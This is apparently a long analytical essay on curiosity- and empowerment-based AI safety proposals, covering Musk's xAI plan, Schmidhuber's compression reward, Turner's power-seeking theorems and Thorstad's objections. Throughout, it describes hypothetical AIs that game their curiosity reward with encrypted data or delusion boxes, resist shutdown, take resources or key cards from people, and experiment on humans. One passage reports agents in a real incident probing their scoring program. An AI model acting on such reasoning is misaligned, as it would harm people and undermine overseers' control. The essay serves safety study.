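Musk made the argument in a July 2023 online talk about his new AI company, xAI. Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* that Musk said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would find humanity more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

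Musk proposed making an AI curious as an alternative to programming morality into it. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes him in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk objected that somebody would have to decide whose morality to program, and worried that an AI trained to be good could turn into the opposite. He called curiosity the best idea he could come up with for AI safety.

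### Schmidhuber's version

Musk's remarks don't define "interesting", but Schmidhuber (2008) does in *Driven by Compression Progress*. He argues that data becomes temporarily interesting to an observer with limited computing power when the observer learns to predict or compress it better. The reward is the number of bits this saves. Suppose an agent has used 1,000 bits to record 1,000 flashes of light, each red or green. It then notices that the colours alternate, which lets it store the record in 20 bits, so its reward is 980. The next day the record still takes 20 bits, so the reward is zero.

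The New Atlantis (2009) reported on a talk about curiosity that Schmidhuber gave at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He said that a robot in a dark room is bored because its input is already completely compressible, whereas music has patterns it can still learn to compress.

Schmidhuber told The Hindu in *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that curious AIs would be "super interested in us" for as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation. Later they would become more interested in other AIs and move into space, where there is far more sunlight. In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he called this second stage a sort of protection "through lack of interest". According to the programme description for Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he argues that superintelligent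 AI scientists would be motivated to protect life.

On this account, an AI would protect people at first because they interest it, and leave them alone later because they bore it. People would be safe in the first stage only if the AI's research were harmless, and in the second only if it had no use for the land, energy and materials they depend on. Schmidhuber pointed out to The Hindu that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are still lots of frogs. He also conceded that people have accidentally exterminated many species, which is the kind of harm one would expect from an indifferent AI. The sunlight available in space doesn't guarantee people's safety, because an AI that starts on Earth could use the resources here as well.

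Schmidhuber also does not expect every AI to be a curious scientist. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that attempts to ensure there are only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed", because many users will give their AIs goals that conflict with human goals.

### How long people stay interesting

An information-seeking agent has no further reason to study a person once it can predict them. Alexander compares this to scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they had their answer, they went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

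People may be so hard to predict that studying them would take a long time, but some of their unpredictability could be noise, which wouldn't hold an information-seeker's attention for long. A surprise-seeker would do better with a random-number generator, which produces more bits per second than a conversation and takes up less space. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some "superstimulus" like this, which people would find very boring.

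### The encrypted-data objection

Schmidhuber's compression reward is supposed to avoid this problem, because an agent makes no progress on pure noise. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a way around this safeguard. In a 2016 talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he recalls raising it with Schmidhuber during questions after a Singularity Summit talk.

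Yudkowsky imagined a machine that encrypts a regular stream, such as a long row of 1s. The result looks random, so the AI has to store it bit by bit. The machine then outputs the key, which lets the AI compress the record to almost nothing. This counts as huge compression progress, and the AI can repeat it any number of times with new keys. Yudkowsky argued that Schmidhuber had thought of science and art as ways to earn the reward but had missed the option that earns the most.

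Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in 2009, and Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* sets it out formally. A pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random, turns a secret seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. With a 30-bit seed, the sequence is about a billion bits long. Once the AI sees the seed, it can replace the sequence with those 30 bits and a short program. Each extra bit in the seed roughly doubles the reward.

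Whether this works depends on how the AI accounts for computation. Looks notes that if only the length of the compressed record matters, an AI that can use any program to compress it gains nothing from seeing the seed. It could already have stored the start of the sequence along with a program that tries every seed until one fits. If there is also a penalty that grows with the logarithm of computing time, the gain is at most about log n for an n-bit seed, or roughly 5 bits for the 30-bit seed. But Schmidhuber intended his principle for agents too limited to search every seed, and the objection applies to them.

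The argument has less force against some other curiosity rewards. An ideal Bayesian agent could learn at most 30 bits about the seed, however long the sequence, and would learn them near the start. Plan2Explore's reward would probably fade too, as it does for a noisy screen. But an agent rewarded for learning hidden facts of any kind could do without encryption and gain about 226 bits each time it shuffled a pack of cards face down and turned them over.

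Looks suggests weighting the data in advance so that an AI gets credit for progress on books or human faces but not on pseudorandom sequences. This might keep the AI's attention on people. However, the designers would then be deciding what is worth knowing, which is a small part of the moral programming Musk hoped to avoid.

### What else the same resources could teach

Musk compares humanity with lifeless planets, but an AI choosing what to do with the Earth would have many other options. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make this objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans" are not an efficient way to produce truths.

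Alexander describes what a curious AI might prefer to protecting people. After a thousand years of studying us, it might find intelligent lizards more interesting and replace us with them. It might also be curious about the wrong parts of us. If fingerprints turned out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about people, it could grow a trillion fingers in vats. Alexander himself predicts that it would scan everyone, get rid of their bodies and run simulations instead, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

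The simulations are a weak point in this prediction if the AI seeks exact information gain. An ideal reasoner gains no information from running a simulation, because the output follows from what it already believes. If the scans left the AI unsure how people behave, it would have to test its simulations against real people, but it might need only a few, and none once the scans were good enough. An AI with limited computing power could learn from the simulations themselves, since it can't foresee every consequence of what it knows.

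### Studying people is not the same as treating them well

An AI that kept people because it found them interesting might still harm them. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

A small example shows why kindness has no advantage here. An AI is studying one person. It thinks they have one of two ways of making conversation and one of eight ways of reacting to severe distress, all equally likely and unrelated to each other. Talking to them will reveal 1 bit and distressing them will reveal 3. If it has time for a single session, an information-seeker will choose distress. With two sessions, it has more options:

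| Plan | First session | Second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk twice | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Cause distress, after which the person won't talk | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Talk, then cause distress | 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 bits |

The best plan starts with a friendly conversation, so an observer who saw only the first session might conclude that the AI was kind. The person's willingness to talk affects the order of the sessions but doesn't make the second one less attractive to the AI. If the numbers were reversed, the AI would start with the conversation and still go on to cause distress, because that would add 1 bit.

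A curious machine may well learn more from harmful experiments on people than from harmless ones. Researchers have had centuries to talk to people and watch them go about their lives, while ethical rules forbid many studies that would hurt their subjects. There is therefore probably a lot still unknown about people that a machine could learn only by mistreating them.

### Whether designers could build the right kind of curiosity

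Alexander also doubts that designers could make an AI maximally curious. Suppose they reward it whenever it seems curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, but it has learned the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, since it would then know everything about what remained. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate matters.

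This problem is less severe for rewards such as ensemble disagreement, which a program calculates without anyone judging whether the agent seems curious. But the reward might still not match what its designers mean by curiosity, and a trained agent might pursue something that was only correlated with the reward in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares think Musk's plan has already failed publicly. In 2025, xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that an instruction can have unintended effects. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the instruction concerned which claims Grok should make and did not reward it for learning.

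Musk's worry that a moral AI could flip into its opposite isn't a reason to prefer a curious one either. Alexander sees little evidence that such flips are common, and points out that a curious AI could also flip and prefer boring moon rocks to interesting people. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI with curiosity as its fixed goal would have no reason to obey that order.

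### The best case for protection

Human culture, unlike a machine with a fixed rule, keeps producing new things to learn about. Extinction would end this permanently, so a patient AI might be reluctant to cause it. Suppose free people provide 1 bit of new information a day and the AI discounts each day by a factor of 0.997. The other figures are equally invented:

| Use of the Earth | First day | Each later day | Discounted total |
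|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people free | 1 bit | 1 bit | 333 bits |
| Destroy everyone in one huge experiment | 300 bits | 0 bits | 300 bits |
| Keep people as experimental subjects | 2 bits | 2 bits | 667 bits |
| Replace people with something else | 0 bits | 3 bits | 997 bits |

The AI prefers free people to the huge experiment, as Musk and Schmidhuber would hope, but only if it is patient. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, leaving people free is worth only 100 bits, and the AI prefers the experiment. Human novelty also has to be learnable, and leaving people free has to teach the AI more than any other use of the same resources, including experimenting on them. Arguably, captives would behave in less varied ways and teach the AI less. That would be a reason to leave most people free, but not to spare all of them from experiments.

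An AI that wants to know about the past as well as the present has some reason to be cautious about destroying things, because destruction is permanent. It would want to read a person's papers before shredding them, because afterwards it could never find out what they said. Once it had copied them, the originals would be worth much less to it. It might likewise settle for detailed records of people. It would need living people only if it could learn things from them that it couldn't learn from records, or if it didn't yet know what it would want to ask.

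Defenders can also point out that in people, curiosity usually comes with restraint. Biologists who are fascinated by a rare bird generally try to protect it. But they may value the bird as well as information about it, and they live among people who would object if they harmed it. Explaining how children learn values in an interview with The Hindu, Schmidhuber said that adults let children play and explore but punish them for burning ants with a lens. His account suggests that restraint is separate from curiosity. An AI could perhaps learn restraint in the same way, but then value learning would be protecting people from its curiosity.

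## How empowerment relates to formal definitions of power

A curious AI might harm people while studying them, whereas an AI that seeks empowerment might take control away from them. AI safety researchers have long argued that capable agents will seek power almost whatever their goals are, because power helps with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using a measure of power they call POWER. POWER resembles empowerment, but the two measures can disagree, and the theorem does not carry over directly to empowerment.

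### POWER as the ability to achieve many goals

The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the average runs over some distribution of such functions. V*(s) is the highest expected return that an agent starting in s could get under R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount weights on the remaining steps, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ / (1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns a sum of rewards into an average reward per step. Without this fraction, the value would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

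One can think of POWER at a state s as the reward per step an agent would get, on average, if it learned its reward function only after arriving in s and then pursued it perfectly.

Suppose each place where the agent can end up in the three-door example has an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Behind the left and middle doors, the agent can't choose the outcome, so its expected reward is 1/2. In the workshop, it can walk to whichever of the four rooms has the highest reward. The expected maximum of n such draws is n / (n + 1), so its expected reward there is 4/5. Empowerment ranks the doors the same way, at 0, 0 and 2 bits.

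Both measures rise with the number of end states the agent can choose from, but at different rates:

| End states to choose from | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.800 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.889 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

Each doubling of the number of reachable rooms adds one bit of empowerment, while POWER levels off because the best of a thousand rooms is hardly better than the best of a hundred. The two measures can therefore favour different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a corridor leads to 16 rooms, and a lift is equally likely to lead to 1,024 rooms or to one. The corridor gives 4 bits of empowerment and the lift an average of 5, so an agent that maximises expected empowerment takes the lift. The corridor's POWER is 0.94 and the lift's averages 0.75, so an agent preparing only for an unknown task would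 take the corridor.

POWER also depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution rewards only one state, that state has the most POWER, even if the agent is switched off in it. A designer could therefore make POWER reflect human wishes by averaging over goals that people are likely to have, whereas empowerment has no reward distribution to choose.

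### Where the two measures disagree

Empowerment is measured over a fixed number of steps, and its value can depend on whether that number is odd or even. Suppose an agent in a hall must step into one of two alcoves and then return to the hall, over and over. Its empowerment is 1 bit for an odd number of steps, because it can end up in either alcove, and 0 bits for an even number, because it is always back in the hall. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an environment with this kind of alternation, where empowerment does not converge as the horizon grows. POWER takes every future step into account. In the hall, it approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent spends half its time in the better alcove, where the average reward is 2/3, and half in the hall, where it is 1/2.

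Empowerment can also overlook choices the agent makes along the way. For example, in each of two buildings, an agent spends the morning in one of two rooms, then moves to one of two other rooms and stays there. In the first building, each morning room leads to only one evening room. In the second, each leads to both.

| Measure | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment one step ahead | 1 bit | 1 bit |
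| Empowerment two steps ahead | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| POWER with γ = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Distinct routes | 2 | 4 |

The second building gives the agent more control, since it can be in whichever room it prefers both in the morning and in the evening. Empowerment doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on where the agent is at the end of the horizon. Turner suggests one could fix the definition by measuring how much information the agent's choices give an observer about its whole route. The second building would then score 2 bits and the first 1 bit.

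POWER also has a weakness, because it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Under that assumption, a lottery player has the power to win, even without knowing which ticket to buy. Turner therefore also defines a version of POWER based on the best policies the agent knows. In his example, an agent has an enormous number of possible actions. Three of the five end states are easy to reach, but only two actions lead to the other two. If rewards are uniform, this version of POWER is 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 if it learns to reach all five. Similarly, when an agent faces an unlabelled panel of buttons, its estimated empowerment rises as it learns what the buttons do.

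### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues' central result is that optimal policies tend to keep options open. Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can end up either switched off or in any of four rooms. Five different rewards can be assigned to these five outcomes in 120 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 24 of them, and one of the rooms does in the other 96, so the agent prefers to stay on in four cases out of five.

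The theorem defines "most" reward functions by taking any reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many versions favour each option. Whenever being switched off has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of the first room makes that room the best outcome. Each version that favours being switched off is therefore paired with a different version that favours staying on, so at least as many versions favour staying on as favour being switched off.

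The theorem requires that everything the agent could do after taking the smaller option has a counterpart after taking the larger one, once the states are relabeled. When this symmetry holds, along with some conditions on how the options connect, the result applies at every discount factor. The requirement is weaker if the agent optimizes only its long-run average reward, because only the states or cycles in which it finally settles need counterparts. Shutdown usually qualifies as the smaller option, since an agent that is switched off stays in a single state.

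Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while other directions keep thousands of outcomes reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's actual score. The same reasoning suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because it can't undo the damage, so a preference for keeping options open can protect people's belongings as well as threaten them.

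The theorem applies only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. In real tasks, agents usually can't observe everything, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they caution that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorem also counts all shuffled versions of a reward function equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a reason. Turner's thesis extends the argument beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that designers can direct towards different goals by changing parameters. The extended result still holds only for most parameter settings, and a given training process might favour unusual ones.

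### Power as a means and power as the goal

An agent with an ordinary goal seeks power only if power helps with that goal, so Turner and colleagues had to count the goals for which it does. Counting is unnecessary for an agent that maximises empowerment, because its goal is to have influence over its future observations. The agent will certainly pursue that influence, though whether it amounts to power in any worrying sense is a separate question.

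The two kinds of agent behave differently once they have power. Suppose the agent can stay in the workshop as long as it likes before choosing a room. An agent rewarded for being in the third room goes there at once and gives up its 2 bits of empowerment. An agent rewarded for empowerment stays in the workshop indefinitely, because it would lose its options by choosing a room.

An agent that seeks power for its own sake can also take a different route from one that pursues a particular reward. Turner describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. POWER averages how much reward different goals could yield, so a state can have high POWER even if going there is suboptimal for most goals. An agent that sought high-POWER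 states for their own sake would always take the first action. An empowerment-maximiser would too, if its horizon was long enough to include the extra end state that action makes reachable.

In the off-switch example, 24 of the 120 reward functions are exceptions to the theorem. They make the agent willing to be switched off, and a careful designer might find one of them. Empowerment allows no such exceptions, because an agent that is switched off has 0 bits of empowerment however one labels the states.

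Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. One often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, suppose one option gives access to outcomes A and B, and another to C, D and E. An agent that wants A takes the first, even though the second is better for most goals. An agent that maximises empowerment takes the second because it offers 1.58 bits of empowerment rather than 1, so its behaviour is easier to predict.

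Tarsney thinks that predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In the example, a third option that gave access to all five outcomes would serve every goal at least as well as the other two. An agent with an ordinary goal would then have as much reason to take it as an agent that wants empowerment for its own sake.

### Whether universal AI maximises empowerment

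If the most capable AI systems would maximise empowerment whatever their designers rewarded, it would matter much less whether empowerment was a means or a goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue for something close to that premise in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They study AIXI, the idealised Bayesian agent that maximises reward, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own actions.

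Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, that predicts what it will do. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to its objective that pulls ζ towards the optimal policy, π*. They then show that a variational estimate of empowerment splits into two parts:

variational empowerment = mutual information − divergence of π* from ζ

The divergence is a KL divergence summed over the steps in the horizon. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent's variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, and that an AI can seek power for its own sake as well as for the rewards it brings.

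The equation has the same form as Mohamed and Rezende's lower bound on empowerment, and the divergence is the gap between the bound and the true value. The conclusion does not follow, because closing this gap only makes the estimate accurate, and empowerment itself can still be low.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a locked cell, where it can affect nothing, and no reward in the workshop. It starts in the workshop with poor predictions of the optimal policy, then learns that policy and moves to the cell.

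| Stage | Mutual information available | Divergence | Variational empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in the workshop | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Trained, in the cell | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The divergence has vanished, as the argument requires, but the agent has settled in the place with the least empowerment. Reducing the divergence raises the estimate for a given state, but it gives the agent no reason to choose one state over another.

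Another difficulty is that empowerment depends on a hypothetical action distribution, which Hayashi and Takahashi replace with the optimal policy in their derivation. If that policy always picks the same action in a given situation, its actions have no entropy, so the mutual information is zero. Hayashi and Takahashi avoid this in one version of their equations by making the policy partly random, but the result is still the information that policy conveys, which may be well below the maximum.

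Their appendix also weakens the case for a separate drive. They explain there that the added term doesn't change which policy is optimal, and that it drops out of the agent's choice of action when the optimal policy is deterministic. The term therefore can't make a fully trained agent seek more power than it would seek for the reward alone.

Hayashi and Takahashi also compare two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They are right that an agent seeking empowerment would prefer the first. AIXI would prefer that region only if it expected the extra options to bring more reward later, which is the instrumental reason that Turner and colleagues study. The paper has no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power. It gives a reasonable account of what an agent with an empowerment bonus would do, but it doesn't show that every universal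 AI has such a bonus.

### Which objections to power-seeking theorems apply to empowerment

Philosophers have questioned how much the theorems support fears of an AI catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

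This is a good reason to doubt that an agent with several goals would seek power regardless of its other goals. It doesn't apply to an agent whose only reward is empowerment, since such an agent has nothing to weigh against more power. An agent that receives an empowerment bonus on top of other rewards is between these two cases, and how strongly it seeks power depends on the other rewards and the size of the bonus.

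Thorstad also objects to counting shuffled reward functions. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and nothing else above 2. Most shuffled versions of its values would make it resist shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. It also wasn't necessarily lucky to get those values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round. The same might be true of a system that is good at learning values.

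The argument undermines predictions that rely on counting possible goals, but not predictions about an agent deliberately built to maximise empowerment, because those don't rely on a count. It leaves open whether training would produce an agent that pursued the reward its designers gave it, which is uncertain for any reward.

In his third objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the symmetry theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger is easy to fix, by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to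 what the agent would do.

For an agent with an ordinary goal, one sheep might well be about as good as another. For an agent that maximises empowerment, it wouldn't matter that they were all sheep, as long as it could tell the states apart. With 1,024 distinguishable states and an action for each, Dreamland would give it 10 bits of empowerment at every step. The objection therefore suggests a way to contain such an agent, similar to the mirror that Cannell described.

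But the containment would work only if Dreamland offered more empowerment than the agent expected to find elsewhere. It would fail if designers had measured empowerment over the physical world, because counting sheep in Dreamland changes very little there. The agent would also have a reason to protect the computer running Dreamland before entering, because its empowerment would drop to zero if somebody switched the computer off.

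Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' results bear mainly on whether an AI would avoid shutdown, and that a separate argument is needed to show that it would disempower people. The same is true of empowerment, which gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off, but how far it would go beyond that depends on how much people limit its options. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off some of an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

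### Control over sensors and power over people

In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power if it can achieve its goals, and Thorstad points out that these could include saving whales or benefiting humanity. Empowerment is even further from the everyday meaning of power, because it can refer to just an agent's influence over its own sensor readings a few steps from now. For example, Mantiuk and colleagues' empowered agent was not seeking power over people when it stayed in its corner.

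This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the word "empowerment" as evidence of danger, but it holds only if the agent has a short horizon and limited sensors and nobody else is competing for the same options. Turner and colleagues say there is not yet a formal account of when power-seeking agents disempower others. They cite experiments in which an agent that minimised a person's empowerment acted as an adversary, and others in which maximising it produced helpful behaviour. An agent that maximises its own empowerment isn't trying to raise or lower anyone else's, so its effect on people depends on the situation.

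A small example shows how a conflict can arise. A robot and a person share a building with four rooms and one key card. Each day, anyone with a card must try one room, and anyone without a card stays in the hall. Each room fits only one of them. The person goes first and picks a room at random, and the robot can't tell which room is occupied until it tries the door. If the room is taken, the robot spends the day in the hall.

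The robot can leave the card with the person, have a second card made, or take the only card. If both have cards, the robot gets into its chosen room three times in four. Otherwise it ends up in the hall, where its position carries no information about which room it tried. Its empowerment is therefore three quarters of 2 bits, or 1.5 bits.

| Robot's choice | Robot's empowerment | Person's empowerment | Total |
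|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the card with the person | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Have a second card made | 1.5 bits | 2 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Take the only card | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Sharing gives the highest total, but the robot takes the card because the person's free choice of room adds noise to the link between the robot's actions and their results. Taking the card removes that choice and the noise it causes. If each room has a uniform random reward, POWER ranks the robot's three choices in the same order as empowerment does, with values of 0.5, 0.725 and 0.8.

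A robot with an ordinary goal might take the card too, but if it only had to fetch a book, it could return the card afterwards without losing anything. The empowered robot would lose 2 bits for every day without the card.

The short-horizon reply is partly right. If the robot looks only one step ahead and has to cross the hall to reach the card, it may never discover the card's value. If its sensors can't distinguish one room from another, the card is worth much less to it. But designers who want a more capable agent will probably give it a longer horizon and better sensors, and both make the card more attractive.

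Gallow's point also applies in some versions of the example. Suppose the person, if left with a card, would unlock four more rooms that the robot can't open. The robot would then have eight rooms to try, with a one-in-eight chance of finding the one it chose occupied. Its empowerment would be seven eighths of 3 bits, or 2.63 bits. Taking the card would give it only 2 bits, so it would share. If it then learned to unlock the extra rooms itself, it could get all 3 bits by taking the person's card.

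## Whether curiosity leads to power-seeking or to self-destruction

An agent that maximises empowerment has a direct reason to take the key card, because the card gives it options. An information-seeking agent gets no reward for having options, but it would also take the card if it could learn something in the rooms. Some researchers conclude that a curious agent will protect itself and gather resources so that it can keep learning. Others have proved that an agent that explores thoroughly enough will end up destroying or disabling itself.

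### Power as a means to information

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a convergent instrumental value, which is anything that raises an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the standard example of an agent that only calculates digits of π. Such an agent would have reasons to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats, because more resources would help it calculate.

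The same reasoning applies to information. An agent can receive observations only while it is running. It also needs access to places it hasn't seen, instruments that detect what its own sensors miss, and computing power to interpret the results and plan the next experiment.

How strong these reasons are depends on the agent's planning horizon. Suppose an agent learns 1 bit a day with its present instruments. It could instead spend 10 days acquiring a telescope, learning nothing in the meantime, and then learn 3 bits a day.

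| Days the agent looks ahead | Present instruments | Telescope first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 bits | 6 bits |
| 15 | 15 bits | 15 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 270 bits |

The table assumes there is plenty left to learn. If only 12 bits remained and the telescope only sped up learning, the agent would have all of them after 12 days without it and after 14 days with it, so it would do without the telescope. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that plans far ahead in a world full of things it can't yet observe. A capable agent in the real world would probably fit that description.

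*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) treats this tendency as useful. It argues that curiosity creates pressure for "capability expansion", because an agent may learn more by seeing more, doing more, delegating more or coordinating better with people and tools. It also argues that developing truly capable agents requires placing them in the physical world instead of a computer sandbox. But sandboxes are a large part of why curious agents have been harmless so far.

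None of this shows that the agent would take anything from people. It might buy the telescope, or study mathematics, which requires little besides computing power. Thorstad takes up Gallow's argument that showing that agents will seek power in a problematic sense requires substantive assumptions about their nature and motivations. We do know a pure information-seeker's motivation, and it includes no objection to taking a hospital's computers. Whether the agent would take them still depends on how much it could learn with them, whether it could get them some other way and whether people would stop it.

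Hayashi and Takahashi go further and claim that power-seeking can come directly from curiosity, even when power brings no immediate reward. But they treat curiosity-driven exploration and empowerment maximisation as the same thing. At the three doors, the information-seeker chooses the machine, where it controls nothing, over the workshop, where it could control the outcome but has nothing to learn. Curiosity gives an agent a reason to seek control only when control leads to informative observations.

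An agent may also seek information in pursuit of other goals, and Tarsney lists information among the things that help with most goals. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that agents in a real security incident seemed to act mainly to understand the program that scored them, seeking information as a means rather than as an intrinsic reward.

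There is little experimental evidence on whether curious agents gather resources. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes testing whether limited resources, which make otherwise stable patterns of behaviour unsustainable, reduce the typical failures of intrinsic rewards. Scarcity might well stop an agent from staring at a noisy screen, but it would also give it a new reason to collect whatever was scarce.

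### Why the POWER theorem does not settle the question

Turner and colleagues' theorem about POWER, their average over many possible goals, concerns reward functions that give each state a fixed number. A curiosity reward can change even when the state is the same. The machine behind the middle door gives a reward of 2 bits on the first visit and nothing on the second, although the room hasn't changed. Burda, Edwards and colleagues write in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) that "what is new and novel becomes old and boring with time". In their agents, the reward changes as the predictive network learns, and it can also change as the features that the network predicts change.

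The reward becomes fixed again if the state includes the agent's beliefs. "In the machine room, rule unknown" and "in the machine room, rule known" are then different states, with rewards of 2 bits and 0 bits. For Plan2Explore, the state would have to include the weights of the five predictors and the rest of the world model.

Even after this repair, the theorem has little bearing on curiosity. Most of the shuffled reward functions it counts have nothing to do with learning. One of them gives a reward of 2 bits for visiting the machine when the agent already knows the rule. Information gain is just one of these functions, and an unusual one, so it may not favour an option that most of them favour. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, but there can be infinitely many possible beliefs.

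A simpler argument applies to shutdown and doesn't require counting reward functions. An agent never expects to gain less than 0 bits of information, and an agent that has been switched off gains exactly 0. A pure information-seeker therefore never expects to lose by staying on, and it expects to benefit as long as it could still learn something. This argument doesn't cover the case where the most informative experiment might also destroy the agent.

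### Game-playing agents that avoided dying

Burda and colleagues ran the first large study of agents that had only a curiosity reward. They used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two mazes, a juggling task and a four-legged robot. The reward was the agent's error in predicting features of the next image. The agents learned by trial and error, without planning in a world model. Most results were averages of three runs.

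The researchers recorded the game scores but did not use them for training. They also withheld the signal that an episode has ended, because it can reveal a lot about the task. For example, in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will get a high score. Without the signal, losing the last life was a transition to the start of the game.

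| Features the agent predicted | Share of Atari games in which it outscored random play |
|---|---|
| Features that help identify the agent's last action | 75% |
| Features from a fixed network with random weights | 70% |

Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. In *Breakout*, each brick the agent hit made the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict, so curiosity raised the score. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

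Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity fits these games because game designers arrange new sights to guide players through them. But the curious agents failed to beat random play, a low standard, in at least a quarter of the Atari games, and they did worse than random play in a few, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*.

The agents learned to avoid dying. Death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so they earned little reward there. According to Burda and colleagues, such an agent avoids death only if what follows it is predictable.

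This is weak evidence that curiosity produces self-preservation. If each death had led to a new level, the same reward would have encouraged the agent to die. The agents also died repeatedly while learning to avoid death, which a machine that can't restart couldn't do. The study does show that an agent can learn to protect itself without any reward for survival, if its surroundings make survival the more interesting option.

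### Agents that could deceive themselves

An agent that can change its own observations might not need the outside world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers what four idealised agents would do with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that rewrites observations however the agent chooses. The box represents any shortcut a real agent might use to tamper with its inputs.

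| Agent | What it is rewarded for | Would it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal in its observations | Yes, to show itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Yes, if faking them is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting each observation correctly | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
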